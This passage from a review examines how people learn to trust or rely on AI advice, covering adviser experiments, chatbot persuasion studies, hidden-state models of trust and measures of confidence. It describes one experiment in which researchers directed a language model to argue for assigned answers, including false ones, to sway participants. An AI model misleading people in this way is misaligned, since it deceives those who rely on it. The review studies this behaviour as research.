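Suppose Ana had been wrong on claims 1 and 3, where she felt surest. If the AI had made the same mistakes, its actual accuracy would be 40%, but her weighted estimate would still be 58%. If it had instead contradicted her on those claims and been right, its accuracy would be 80%, but her estimate would fall to 24%. Without feedback, she would prefer the AI that shared her mistakes to the one that could have corrected them.

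Pescetelli and Yeung tested this in three experiments with about fifty people each. Participants saw two boxes of dots for 160 milliseconds, judged which held more and rated their confidence. They then heard an opinion from one of several advisers. The advisers were simulated people with photographs and recorded voices, not AI systems. The researchers adjusted the difficulty so that everyone was right about 71% of the time. About half the participants heard a tone whenever their final answer was wrong.

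In the first experiment, the advisers' mistakes were independent of the participants'. People were influenced more by advisers who were right 80% of the time than by those right 60% of the time, and feedback made no detectable difference to this. But with only 23 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference.

The second experiment separated accuracy from agreement. One adviser was right only 60% of the time but agreed with participants 80% of the time, because she usually endorsed their mistakes. Another was right 80% of the time but agreed only 60% of the time. Without feedback, participants' trust ratings followed agreement and showed no effect of accuracy. Accuracy had some effect on how far they changed their answers. This fits the weighted rule, since people tend to be less sure when they are wrong. Participants who received feedback rated the more accurate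 advisers higher, but still preferred those who agreed with them.

In the third experiment, all the advisers were equally accurate and agreed with people equally often, but in different cases. Without feedback, people gave more trust to an adviser who tended to back their confident answers than to one who agreed regardless of confidence. With feedback, they most trusted the adviser who tended to back their correct answers when they were unsure, whose advice was the most informative. The weighted rule wrongly predicted that people would trust this adviser least without feedback. People seem to use something like this rule, but not this exact version.

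A radiologist who reads the same X-ray as an AI is in a similar position to the participants in the second experiment. If she rarely learns the true diagnosis, she may come to trust the AI partly because the same shadows mislead them both.

### Five conversations with a chatbot

Jones and colleagues studied how people learn from experience in conversations with language models. Each participant had four introductory conversations about questions they had felt sure of, two of which they had answered correctly and two incorrectly. The researchers told the AI which answer to argue for and allowed it to make false claims. In these four conversations, it argued for the right answer always, half the time or never, depending on the participant's group. In a fifth conversation, it argued against the participant's answer in every group. The table shows how often people switched to the AI's answer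 in the fifth conversation.

| Experiment | Adviser | Right answers shown | Always right before | Half right before | Always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (123 students) | AI | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 (128 students) | AI | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 (420 students) | AI | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3 | AI | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 3 | One-line hint | Yes | 25% | – | 6% |
| 3 | One-line hint | No | 19% | – | 16% |
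| 4 (263 adults) | AI | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |
| 4 | Human | Yes | 51% | 45% | – |

The switching rates in experiments 1 and 2 are high partly because the last question was one the participant had been very unsure about. In experiment 3, the last question was the one they had answered correctly with the most confidence, so every switch was a mistake. Experiment 4 used questions that people felt sure of, whether or not they were right.

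In the first three experiments, the AI's record mattered only when participants saw the right answers. When they didn't, the difference between 48% and 38% in experiment 3 could be due to chance. *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, a 2026 experiment on AI recommendations, also gave participants no feedback and found no overall learning.

People may still be able to judge an AI without feedback, because this design removed the most useful clue, which is how often the AI agrees with them. Whatever its record, the AI agreed with each participant on two of the introductory questions and disagreed on two, and participants felt about equally sure of all four. If they were 90% confident throughout, Pescetelli and Yeung's rule would give every AI the same score: (0.9 + 0.9 + 0.1 + 0.1) / 4 = 50%. Jones and colleagues balanced agreement deliberately, so the result shows that the content of the conversations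 was not enough to teach people which AI to trust.

Confidence was also a poor guide to accuracy, because the researchers had chosen questions that people often get wrong. Of the answers that participants gave with at least 90% confidence, 45% were incorrect. People might notice a bad adviser sooner on everyday questions, where strong convictions are more often right.

Participants learned something from the conversations about whether the AI was right. In the introductory conversations of experiment 3 without feedback, the AI persuaded 81% of those who disagreed with it if it was arguing for the truth, and 48% if it was arguing for a falsehood. But people who had resisted its false claims were no more sceptical of it in the last conversation. They may have been confident enough to keep their own answers but not confident enough to conclude that the AI was unreliable.

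### Trust gained and trust lost

Feedback helped people learn about the AI, but it did not always improve their answers. In experiment 3, 67% of people who had seen the AI be right four times switched from a correct answer to its wrong one, compared with 38% of those who had talked to the same AI without feedback. Switching was reasonable for the people with feedback, because the AI had been right every time and they had often been wrong when they felt sure. But trusting an adviser for its good record does harm when the adviser makes a mistake or deceives people.

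Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in language models starts high and is lost rather than gained. In the first conversation of experiment 4, before the AI had any record, it persuaded 83% of the people who disagreed with it, which left little room for an increase. But the gap between 38% and 67% looks like a gain, as does another comparison from experiment 4. When the AI argued equally often for true and false answers, 74% of people switched in their first conversation, and 90% switched after four conversations in which the AI had been right.

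People's ratings of the AI also didn't match their behaviour. In experiment 1, they rated the consistently wrong AI 2.5 out of 7 for reliability, yet 61% of them switched to its answer. The researchers expected about 40% to switch by chance because people had so little confidence in their own answers, which makes the 61% less extreme than it seems. Still, someone who had fully learned that an AI was always wrong would have taken its disagreement as confirmation of her own answer.

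People do not seem to need a conversation to learn from an AI's track record. Conversations were more persuasive than one-line hints overall (42% against 17%), but when people received feedback, a good record increased switching for both.

### Human advisers

In experiment 4, some participants talked to another person instead of an AI. Across all five conversations, participants adopted the answer assigned to the AI 83% of the time and the answer assigned to the human adviser 65% of the time. In the last conversation, a perfect record clearly made people more likely to adopt the AI's answer, but it had no detectable effect for human advisers.

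This was not a clean test of whether people trust machines more than other people. The researchers didn't tell participants whether their adviser was human, and 53% of those with a human adviser thought it was an AI. The human advisers had to argue for answers they often didn't believe, on subjects they might know little about, and their messages were about a quarter as long as the AI's. Even when arguing for the right answer, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with 5% for the AI. Even if feedback confirmed that a human adviser's answer was right, the explanation could give people reason to doubt that the adviser knew why.

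The first three experiments used students at one American university, with an average age of about 21, and experiment 4 used American adults recruited online. Participants earned no extra money for correct answers. All five conversations took place in one session. Participants received either immediate, authoritative feedback or none, whereas someone who takes an AI's career advice may wait years for an outcome that also depends on many other factors.

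### A model with hidden states

The learning rules above describe what a person thinks of an adviser, but not when she will follow it. Li, Lu and Yin (2023), in *Modeling Human Trust and Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, connect the two with a hidden Markov model. The model assumes that at each decision a person is in one of a few unobserved states, which the researchers interpret as levels of trust. It has three parts:

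- a starting rule, which gives the probability of each state from the person's background and the first task;
- a transition rule, which gives the probability of moving from one state to another, depending on the current task, whether she accepted the last piece of advice, and whether it was right;
- a reliance rule, which gives the probability of accepting advice in each state, and which can also depend on the task and the last outcome.

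Suppose Ana accepts 90% of the AI's advice in the high state and 40% in the low state, and at first she is equally likely to be in either. She accepts a piece of advice, which raises the probability that she was in the high state to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.20) = 69%. The advice turns out to be wrong. If accepting wrong advice moves a person from high to low 30% of the time and from low to high 5% of the time, the probability that she is now in the high state is 0.69 × 0.70 + 0.31 × 0.05 ≈ 50%. The probability that she accepts the next piece of advice is therefore 0.50 × 0.90 + 0.50 × 0.40 = 65%.

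Li and colleagues estimated such numbers with an algorithm that searched for the values that made people's recorded decisions most likely, taking every possible sequence of hidden states into account. The data came from 245 online workers, who each judged whether each of 20 people earned more than $50,000 a year. They saw the AI's prediction together with the person's details, and learned the right answer after each decision. The AI was right on 15 of the 20. Everyone earned 10 points for a right answer, but some lost 5 points for a wrong one and others lost 20. The researchers tried between two and six states and settled on three.

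They then tested whether the hidden Markov model could predict the decisions of people whose data it had not been fitted to. They compared it with three general-purpose prediction methods, a model in which people weigh the costs and benefits of accepting advice, and a model in which trust rises and falls according to a fixed formula. The hidden Markov model predicted individual decisions best. The fixed-formula model was sometimes as good at predicting what share of people would accept the advice on each task, but clearly worse at predicting individual decisions.

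Removing the last outcome from either the transition rule or the reliance rule made predictions noticeably worse, but removing the task's details from the reliance rule did not. So recent experience seems to affect reliance both immediately and through a lasting change.

### Do the states deserve the name "trust"?

Li and colleagues fitted the model, calculated how often people in each state accepted advice, and labelled the states low, medium and high trust accordingly. They did not ask people how much they trusted the AI, so "high trust" means only that people in that state usually agreed with it. Someone might also agree more because she is tired or has lost confidence in herself. Feedback could cause that loss of confidence, because when there are only two possible answers, someone who rejected the AI's advice and learns that it was right also learns that she was wrong.

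Only some of the estimated transitions fit the idea of trust. People in the high state were 15 percentage points more likely to stay there if the advice they had just accepted was right than if it was wrong. But people in the low state were 23 points less likely to move up to the medium state after accepting right advice than after accepting wrong advice, which is the opposite of what we would expect from trust. This could be noise, since people in the low state accept little advice and so provide few examples.

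Better prediction from a model with inferred states shows that a person's earlier history, and not only her last outcome, helps predict whether she will agree with the AI. Any lasting influence on agreement could produce this result, so it does not establish that the states represent trust either. Calling them trust would be better supported if they matched separate trust ratings, or if they changed when people learned something about the AI but nothing about themselves.

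### Early errors and recovery

If Ana only counts successes, the timing of the AI's mistakes doesn't affect her final estimate, but an early mistake lowers her estimate more at the time. If the AI gets two answers right and the third wrong, its record drops from 100% to 67%. If it then makes no more mistakes, its record rises to 75%, 80% and eventually 95% after twenty answers. If its only mistake is instead on the twentieth answer, its record drops from 100% to 95%.

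This makes it harder to interpret studies of recovery. In *Mitigative Strategies for Recovering From Large Language Model Trust Violations*, 68 people rated their trust in a language model as it answered twenty trivia questions and got the third one wrong. Trust fell immediately, then recovered along a logarithmic curve, quickly at first and then more slowly. Confidence scores, explanations of what the system could do and a chance to give feedback did not differ in their effect on recovery. Simply counting right and wrong answers would produce a similar curve, so its shape is not evidence that people keep holding the mistake against the system. Because the mistake always came third, the experiment also can't show whether early mistakes do more harm than late ones.

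Some mistakes seem to have longer-lasting effects. *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (2023) reports that as few as five confidently wrong answers reduced trust over many later interactions. When the AI was overconfident about only one type of question, people lost trust in it for that type. A model with a single level of trust would not capture this. The loss of trust may be sensible, since a confident mistake also shows that the AI's stated confidence is unreliable.

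The effect of mistaken advice also depends on whether people followed it. *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (2021) found that seeing outcomes generally increased trust in an AI that was more accurate than people. But when someone had trusted the AI and it did worse than they would have done alone, their trust and performance both fell on the next task.

Pareek (2024) notes that improving an AI's accuracy often fails to restore trust to its earlier level, and can help only if people are able to notice the improvement. Someone who stops consulting an AI after a bad mistake will not see its later successes, while continued use exposes its later failures. Excessive distrust can therefore last longer than excessive trust, provided that people learn the outcomes.

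### Longer use

Reliance can also fall when an AI makes no mistakes. In the finance experiment by Wolczynski and colleagues, people who rated their own skills highly accepted less of the AI's advice over the session if it advised them every time. When the AI sometimes gave no advice, this decline was prevented, but people did not become more willing to accept advice than they had been at the start. Pescetelli and Yeung's rule would predict some decline, because a confident person who keeps hearing recommendations that differ from her choice will count them as errors, even when both options are good.

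That experiment covered only eight decisions. *Long-term Measurements* (2026) reports that controlled studies of longer use typically last weeks, while field studies observe natural use without assigning people to different conditions. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) describes a field study in which logistics professionals came to trust an AI more over time although they recognised its flaws. In *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026), users surveyed in three waves also came to see AI as more reliable.

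These are changes in trust, and reliance may not change with it. They can also have causes other than learning. People disappointed with an AI may stop using it and drop out of the data, and the systems themselves improve.

A measured rise in reliance over months of use would be hard to interpret, because people's own abilities can change too. If Ana gets worse at checking claims because the AI usually does it for her, she will have good reason to accept more of its advice. Her reliance could then look increasingly appropriate even as she becomes less able to catch the AI's mistakes.

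## What reports of confidence reveal about internal confidence

If Ana starts to accept more of the AI's advice, her editor may want to know whether she trusts the AI more or her own judgment less. The editor could ask her to rate how sure she is before each piece of advice, but her rating would depend on how she uses the scale as well as on how sure she is, and being asked may change what she does next.

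### From internal confidence to a rating

Suppose Ana has to rate her confidence as low, medium or high. In the usual model, which *History biases reveal novel dissociations between perceptual and metacognitive decision-making* (2023) describes for judgements about what people see, a rating depends on where an internal signal falls relative to a set of cut-offs. Tejeda and colleagues add noise to this process in their model of reliance. Ana has an internal confidence p, random noise with a standard deviation of σ shifts it up or down, and she compares the result with two cut-offs, v₁ and v₂. The probabilities of the three ratings are

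"low": Φ((v₁ − p) / σ)

"medium": Φ((v₂ − p) / σ) − Φ((v₁ − p) / σ)

"high": 1 − Φ((v₂ − p) / σ),

where Φ is the share of a bell curve that lies below a given number of standard deviations. Statisticians call this an ordered probit model. The table applies it to Ana and her colleague Ben, who both have an internal confidence of 70%.

| | Cut-offs | Noise (σ) | Says "low" | Says "medium" | Says "high" |
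|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 60% and 80% | 10 points | 16% | 68% | 16% |
| Ben | 55% and 65% | 10 points | 7% | 24% | 69% |
| Ana when distracted | 60% and 80% | 30 points | 37% | 26% | 37% |

Ana usually says "medium" and Ben usually says "high", although they are equally sure. People can also give the same ratings when they are not equally sure. For example, someone with an internal confidence of 80% and cut-offs of 70% and 90% would give the same ratings as Ana.

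Tejeda and colleagues get around this by replacing p with an estimate of the person's chance of being right on that problem, based on their ability and the problem's difficulty. This assumes that people feel surer, on average, about problems they are more likely to get right. On any one problem, though, a report of "high" confidence is as likely in the model after a wrong answer as after a right one, so the model leaves out any ability people have to sense when they are wrong.

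A percentage scale gives finer answers, but people can still use it differently. Agarwal and colleagues labelled sections of their slider with phrases from radiology reports, such as "unlikely" for 30 to 50%, which should make radiologists use it more similarly. Reports of 0% and 100% are also a problem because their log-odds are infinite. The researchers treated every report below 5% as 5% and every report above 95% as 95%, so their estimates don't distinguish a radiologist who almost rules out a disease from one who rules it out completely.

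### Calibration, bias and sensitivity

Calibration is only one measure of how accurate a person's confidence is. Confidence bias is average confidence minus the share of answers that are right. Metacognitive sensitivity is how well a person's confidence separates their right answers from their wrong ones. The four people in the next table each gave 100 answers and got 70 right.

| | Reported confidence | Confidence bias (points) | Calibration error (points) | Sensitivity |
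|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% on everything | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| B | 90% on 50 answers (45 right), 50% on 50 (25 right) | 0 | 0 | 74% |
| C | 100% on 60 answers (54 right), 80% on 40 (16 right) | +22 | 22 | 79% |
| D | 90% on 50 answers (35 right), 50% on 50 (35 right) | 0 | 20 | 50% |

Calibration error is the average gap between a stated confidence and the share of answers at that confidence that were right. Sensitivity is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer had a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half, so 50% means the ratings do no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones.

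A is perfectly calibrated, but her reports don't help identify which answers an AI should correct. C's reports are the most useful of the four to an editor who knows her habits, even though she is badly overconfident, because she is probably wrong when she says "80%".

Noise can make a person look overconfident when her internal confidence is perfectly calibrated. Suppose Ana's internal confidence is 60% on half her answers and 80% on the other half, and noise moves each report up or down by ten points. She reports 90% only when her internal confidence is 80%, so she is right on 80% of those answers. She reports 50% only when her internal confidence is 60%, so she is right on 60% of those. She would therefore look overconfident at the top of the scale and underconfident at the bottom. Some of the apparent overconfidence of the fact-checkers who judged Wikipedia statements could come from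 such noise, because the researchers corrected for this exaggeration only in the reports made without the AI. Comparing those corrected reports with the uncorrected ones made with the AI would give people's own evidence a weight above 1 even if they had updated correctly.

*Reverse engineering of metacognition* (Guggenmos and Wyart, 2022) shows that difficulty has a similar effect. Suppose someone has to say which of two boxes holds more dots, and both hold the same number. Noise in her vision will make one box look fuller. If she doesn't know the boxes are equal, she will convert that impression into a confidence between 50% and 100%. Her confidence will average 75%, although her answers are no better than guesses. As the task gets easier, the gap between confidence and accuracy shrinks, so people can look most overconfident on hard questions without any change in how they judge their own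 evidence. This matters for experiments like the one by Jones and colleagues, who deliberately chose questions that people often get wrong.

### Measuring sensitivity

Metacognitive sensitivity also depends on task difficulty. On a hard task people guess more often, and they can't tell which guesses were lucky. Psychologists correct for this with a measure called meta-d′. Here d′ measures how well a person does the task itself, such as telling true claims from false ones, rather than how well she judges advice. An ideal reporter with a given d′ would be more confident when right than when wrong by a predictable amount. Meta-d′ is the d′ an ideal reporter would need for her confidence ratings to separate right from wrong answers as well as the person's ratings do. If Ana's d′ is 1.5 and her meta-d′ is 1.2, her ratings are only as informative as those of an ideal reporter with a d′ of 1.2.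 Meta-d′ divided by d′, here 0.8, is called the M-ratio.

Rahnev (2025), in *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, tested meta-d′, the M-ratio and 15 other measures on existing data. To check that the measures were valid, Rahnev lowered a few confidence ratings by one point for right answers and raised a few by one point for wrong ones. All 17 measures fell. Changing 2% of the ratings lowered the average meta-d′ in one data set from 1.14 to 0.98. Meta-d′ rose strongly as tasks got easier, whereas the M-ratio fell slightly, so dividing meta-d′ by d′ removes most of the effect of difficulty but overcorrects a little.

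The measures were much less successful at describing individuals. In a data set of 70 people tested on six days, the agreement between a person's M-ratios on different days was only 0.16 when Rahnev used 50 answers per day and 0.42 with 400, on a scale where 1 is perfect. For average confidence, agreement was above 0.86 regardless of the number of answers. Rahnev recommends at least 100 answers per person for comparing individuals. Experiments on AI advice often have far fewer, such as the ten puzzles or 16 cars in studies described earlier. With so few answers, an experiment can show that someone tends to give high ratings, but not how well her ratings track her accuracy.

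That missing information could be valuable. Agarwal and colleagues cite follow-up work in which radiologists with better-calibrated beliefs about their own accuracy gained more from the AI, while experience and unaided accuracy did not reliably predict how much they gained. But psychologists have not agreed on an ideal measure. *The confidence-noise confidence-boost (CNCB) model of confidence rating data* (2025) notes that a decade of modelling has not clearly established how to define or measure the efficiency of confidence judgements.

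### Is confidence noisier than other decisions?

When meta-d′ is below d′, information has been lost between the answer and the rating. Many psychologists attribute this to metacognitive noise, which affects confidence but not the answer, and some take it as evidence that a separate mental system produces confidence. Zheng, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Type-1 and type-2 decisions feature computational noise of similar magnitude*, tested a simpler explanation. Choosing an answer requires only judging which side the evidence favours, but rating confidence requires judging how strongly, so any decision that depends on the strength of the evidence might be as noisy as a confidence rating.

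The researchers recruited 319 people online, showed them two squares for 300 milliseconds, one with 100 dots and one with 85, and asked which had more. In one condition, participants then rated their confidence as low (50 to 75%) or high (75 to 100%). In the others, they gave no rating but received a cue favouring one side. The cue meant either that this side was three times as likely to be right or that a correct answer on this side would earn three points instead of one. It appeared before the squares in some conditions and after them in others.

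These conditions call for the same judgement. Someone should answer "right" with high confidence only if the evidence makes "right" at least 75% likely, and should answer "right" against a cue favouring "left" only if the dots alone make it at least 75% likely. The researchers could therefore analyse ratings and cued decisions with the same model by treating a high-confidence "right" as a "right" answer and every other rating as "left".

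People moved their cut-offs in every condition, though not as far as they should have. The cut-offs for the two sides were about 1.7 standard deviations apart for confidence, 1.4 to 1.5 for cues about likelihood, and 0.7 to 0.9 for cues about points, but the estimated noise was similar in all conditions. Ratings therefore seem to be noisy because they require people to judge the strength of their evidence, rather than because a separate system produces them.

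A cue shown after the squares, indicating that left is 3 times more likely, is much like advice from an AI that is right 75% of the time. Overriding it takes the same judgement as giving a high confidence rating. If the result also holds for AI advice, Ana's decisions about whether to follow it will be about as noisy as her confidence ratings.

The researchers could estimate the noise for only 123 to 155 people in each condition, because the model required every participant to show some ability at all three cut-offs. The experiment could have missed small differences between conditions. Numerical labels also did not give people the right cut-offs. The screen reminded participants that "high" meant at least 75%, but a rough calculation from the median cut-offs suggests that they said "high" when the evidence justified about 60%.

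### Where the noise arises

Zheng and colleagues assume that the noise is in the cut-offs, which vary from one judgement to the next. In their model, a cut-off further from the neutral point varies more, but never crosses that point. *How disconfirmatory evidence shapes confidence in decision-making* (2025) instead presents a model with fixed cut-offs, in which noise enters the confidence signal after the choice.

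*Computational characterization of metacognitive ability in subjective decision-making* (2025) uses a third model, called CASANDRE, in which confidence is

(strength of the evidence − decision criterion) / the person's estimate of her own uncertainty.

Here people differ because they are unsure how reliable their evidence is. If Ana's impression of a photograph lies one unit from her criterion and her true uncertainty is 0.5, dividing the distance by the uncertainty should give 2. If she thinks her uncertainty is 1, the result is only 1, and she will report less confidence in the same evidence.

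Researchers often can't tell from ratings alone whether noise affects a person's confidence signal or the cut-off they compare it with. Suppose Ana says "high" when her confidence signal s plus some noise e exceeds a cut-off v. The condition s + e > v is the same as s > v − e, so noise in the signal and noise in a single cut-off would produce identical ratings. Researchers can separate the two only by assuming something about the shape of the noise or by using several cut-offs. Unlike noise in the cut-off, noise in the signal could reverse it, so that Ana answers "true" and a moment later feels that the evidence favours "false". A scale from 50 to 100% would record this only as very low confidence.

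Guggenmos and Wyart also distinguish noise in reading one's own evidence from noise in reporting it, for example when translating a feeling into a position on a slider. The difference matters most for reliance. If the noise arises in the report, Ana may act on a clear sense of how sure she is, and her decisions will look less consistent with her confidence than they are. Noise that arises earlier affects her decisions too, and a better scale will not help. Guggenmos and Wyart's software can estimate either kind, but an analyst has to choose one or compare how well the two fit. The software also allows for four kinds of bias, but its estimates can become unreliable when an analyst includes more than two.

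### When costs affect confidence

A person's confidence should not depend on how bad a mistake would be, because that should affect her decision threshold instead. In *Confidence reports during perceptual decision making dissociate from changes in subjective experience*, Sánchez-Fuenzalida, van Gaal and colleagues (2025) found that penalties for mistakes affect the confidence people report anyway. Participants saw a line for half a second and said whether it was shorter or longer than a reference line, with low or high confidence. On a third of the trials, they instead adjusted another line to match the length they had seen. One group lost five points for wrongly answering "long" and one point for wrongly answering "short", or had these penalties swapped.

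The penalties changed people's answers but not the lengths they reproduced, so the penalties apparently didn't change how long the lines looked. But the length at which people felt least confident also shifted. It shifted whether people rated their confidence together with their answer or afterwards, although the evidence was weaker when they rated it afterwards. Across both experiments, the penalties had a larger effect on answers than on confidence ratings.

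The researchers conclude that information unrelated to perception influences confidence. But some of the shift in confidence could reflect justified doubt. Someone who answers "long" because a wrong "short" would carry a large penalty, even though the line looked slightly short, has good reason to doubt her answer. Asking her how likely the line is to be long, instead of how sure she is of her answer, would remove this ambiguity.

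A cautious decision threshold can also look like a lack of confidence. *Building worlds of your own* (2026) gives the example of a person who reports a signal only when the evidence for it is strong. The paper treats confidence as depending on how far the evidence exceeds the threshold. For most of her "present" answers, the evidence is only slightly above it, so those answers get low confidence ratings. A radiologist who rarely reports a disease could therefore seem unsure when she is only cautious.

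### What asking changes

Having to state her confidence may make Ana reconsider her evidence, or commit her to an answer she would otherwise have given up. An experimenter can measure this effect by asking a randomly chosen half of the participants for a confidence rating. In Fogliato and colleagues' experiment on rearrests, having to answer first was alone enough to change how often people switched, and asking for a confidence rating as well could increase or reduce that effect.

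Seeing an AI's confidence can also change people's own confidence. In *As Confidence Aligns*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 270 Americans to predict whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants made 40 predictions alone, 40 with an AI and another 40 alone, and rated their confidence each time. The AI was right 80% of the time, and its average confidence was also about 80%. It advised some participants. It worked as a partner with others, and whichever of the two was more confident made the decision. For the rest, the AI made the decisions while they watched. Half the participants learned after each prediction whether it was right.

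In the second stage, participants' average confidence moved closer to the AI's, and in the third stage it was still closer than at the start. Their accuracy did not change. Feedback weakened the effect, and among participants who received it, the shift that remained in the third stage could be due to chance. The AI's role made no detectable difference. In the second stage, 201 of the 270 participants were overconfident but less confident than the AI, so moving closer to the AI's confidence made their calibration worse.

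Participants in the second stage rated their own confidence before seeing the AI's answer to that case, so the influence must have come from earlier cases. This is a problem for the sequential procedure, which treats a person's first answer and first rating as unaided. After a few rounds with an AI, a person's rating may partly reflect the AI's past behaviour, even if the answer is still their own.

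The experiment leaves some doubt about why people's confidence moved towards the AI's, because everyone saw an AI with the same average confidence. Most participants started below 80%, so anything that made people surer with practice would look like alignment. Li, Yang and colleagues point out that some people who started above the AI became less confident, but people with unusually high ratings in one stage will tend to have lower ones in the next by chance alone. A stronger test would randomly assign people to AIs with different levels of stated confidence. Even that would not show whether people felt surer or had only learned from the AI which numbers were normal to report. Only a change in how sure they felt should affect how much advice they accept.

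### Paying for accurate probabilities

Li, Yang and colleagues paid a bonus for getting more than 90% of answers right, which gave participants no reason to report their confidence carefully. A scoring rule can reward accurate probabilities directly. Suppose Ana believes that a claim is true with probability p and reports r. If her penalty is the squared distance between r and the truth (1 if the claim is true, 0 if it is false), her expected penalty is

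p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = (r − p)² + p(1 − p).

The second term doesn't depend on her report, so she does best by reporting r = p.

Paying cash according to this score could still distort reports, because people who dislike risk may prefer a safe number near 50%. Agarwal and colleagues avoided this by offering some of their radiologists a fixed $120 if a random number exceeded their average penalty, so the report affected only their chance of winning. If Ana's belief is 60% and the random number is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 1, an honest report on a single claim gives her a 76% chance of the prize, while a report of 90% gives her 67%.

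This works only if people understand the rule or trust the researchers' advice that honest reports give them the best chance of winning. They must also care more about the prize than about anything else their report might achieve. The incentive for any one report is also weak when the penalty is averaged over many. With sixty reports, exaggerating one from 60% to 90% would lower a radiologist's chance of winning by 0.15 percentage points, worth 18 cents. Because a panel of experts defined the right answers, the rule rewarded radiologists for predicting the panel's verdict, which may differ from what they believed about the patient.

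The payments made no significant difference to Agarwal and colleagues' results. The radiologists may already have been reporting as carefully as they could, or the incentive may have been too weak. Either way, a scoring rule can't remove noise that people don't know about or correct an internal confidence that is wrong.

### Repeated reports and other people's reports

Averaging several reports reduces noise. Suppose Ana's internal confidence varies between cases with a standard deviation of 15 points, and her reports add noise with a standard deviation of 10 points. Real differences in confidence then account for 15² / (15² + 10²) = 69% of the variance in her reports. An analyst who used these reports to estimate how much weight Ana gives her own evidence would get 0.69 when the true weight was 1. Averaging four reports per case would raise the estimate to 0.90.

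Averaging her reports assumes that the noise is independent each time and that her internal confidence stays the same. If she remembers her last report and repeats it, four reports provide little more information than one. If she learns something between reports, the average combines her confidence before and after. Averaging also doesn't correct for her cut-offs or any constant bias.

Agarwal and colleagues could correct for noise with other radiologists' reports on the same patient because these contain much of the same evidence from the X-ray, but not the accidents of one radiologist's reading. Economists call such a variable an instrument. In a simplified version without the AI's evidence, the weight a radiologist gives her own evidence is

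d = (change in her final report) / (change in her unaided report),

where both are the average changes that go with a one-unit rise in the other radiologists' reports. If her unaided log-odds rise by 0.60 and her final log-odds by 0.54, d is 0.9. Noise in her unaided report does not bias this ratio, because it is unrelated to what her colleagues reported.

The method works only if her colleagues' reports predict hers, as they clearly did in this experiment. It also assumes that, after the analyst allows for the AI's evidence, their reports are related to her final report only through her own evidence. This assumption would fail if her colleagues saw a shadow that she missed at first but noticed herself on the second reading. Their reports would then predict a change in her final report that her first report could not explain, and the estimate of d would be too high. Correcting for noise changed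 the size of the researchers' estimates but not their main conclusions.

An instrument of this kind estimates an average weight and doesn't show how sure a particular radiologist was about a particular patient. It also relies on evidence that radiologists share, so if a radiologist gives more weight to a private hunch than to something her colleagues would also see, the estimate will miss that difference.

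### Response times and gaze

Behaviour can offer clues to people's confidence without anyone asking them about it. *Suprathreshold perceptual decisions constrain models of confidence* (2022) notes that some models link confidence to the speed of a decision. The usual reasoning is that people gather evidence until they have enough to answer, so a fast answer suggests strong evidence. This assumes that they require the same amount of evidence every time. If Ana is in a hurry, she may answer fast because she has settled for less evidence, and she may answer slowly only because the claim was long.

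The same measurement can also reflect different things. Agarwal and colleagues recorded how long radiologists took and how often they clicked, and treated the clicks as a sign of effort rather than doubt. Radiologists took about 4% longer when they could see the AI's predictions, perhaps because they became less sure or just because they had more to read.

Eye movements raise similar problems. If Ana looks back and forth between the photograph and the AI's answer, she may be weighing one against the other, or she may not have understood the answer. An analyst could compare her eye movements with her confidence ratings to find out which patterns accompany doubt, but any bias in the ratings would carry over into the resulting measure.

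## Why the same choices fit different confidence levels and thresholds

Ratings, response times and eye movements are all imperfect guides to how sure Ana is, so her editor might try to infer it from her choices alone. With enough choices, he could measure how often she accepts the AI's answer as precisely as he liked. But he still couldn't tell whether she rejects it because she has little confidence in it or because she needs a lot of confidence before she accepts an answer.

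### One rate, three unknowns

Suppose that, on a certain kind of claim, the evidence for the AI's answer seems to Ana to have an average strength of m, and varies around that average with a standard deviation of s. She accepts the answer when the evidence exceeds her threshold, τ. The chance that she accepts is then

Φ((m − τ) / s),

where Φ is again the share of a bell curve below a given number of standard deviations. The table compares Ana with two colleagues, measuring evidence in log-odds.

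| | m | τ | s | Accepts | Accepts with one more unit of evidence | Accepts with a threshold one unit higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 31% | 69% | 7% |
| Ben | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 31% | 69% | 7% |
| Cara | 0 | 1 | 2 | 31% | 50% | 16% |

Ben finds the AI more convincing than Ana does but demands more evidence before he follows it. Cara finds it as convincing as Ana does and also demands more evidence than Ana, but her impressions vary twice as much, so they exceed her threshold just as often. All three accept 31% of the AI's answers because (m − τ)/s is −0.5 for each of them. Adding the same amount to m and τ leaves this fraction unchanged, and so does multiplying all three quantities by the same number. Even a million more claims of the same kind would only make the editor's estimate of the 31% more precise.

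Statisticians call this a failure of identification, meaning that no amount of this kind of data could determine the model's hidden quantities. Ana's d′ was so uncertain for a different reason, which is that the estimate relied on only 30 disagreements.

Signal detection theory gives d′ and c definite values by setting the standard deviation, s, to 1 and fixing the zero point in advance. *The interpretation of behavior-model correlations in unidentified cognitive models* calls the value of 1 essentially arbitrary. If Ana's d′ doubles, her impressions of right and wrong advice may have moved twice as far apart, or they may have become half as noisy. If she starts to find all of the AI's advice more convincing, whether right or wrong, her c falls just as it would if she had lowered her threshold.

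### Observations that separate the explanations

The editor could strengthen the evidence by a known amount, for example by raising the AI's displayed probability from 50% to 73%, an increase of one unit of log-odds. Ana and Ben would then accept 69% of its answers, but Cara would accept only 50%, because one unit matters less to someone whose impressions vary so much. This works if people give the AI's probability full weight. If Ana gave it half weight, she would also accept 50%, and the editor would mistake her for Cara.

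He could instead change the payoffs. Making a wrong switch 2.7 times as bad should raise everyone's threshold by one unit, which would lower acceptance to 7% for Ana and Ben and to 16% for Cara. But people tend to move their thresholds too little, and if Ana moved hers by only half a unit, her acceptance rate would again match Cara's. *Dubious decision evidence and criterion flexibility in recognition memory* describes a model in which people set their criterion badly because they misjudge how common each kind of case is, how bad the mistakes are, or how similar the two kinds of case are. A small shift is therefore hard to interpret even when the experimenter knows the payoffs exactly.

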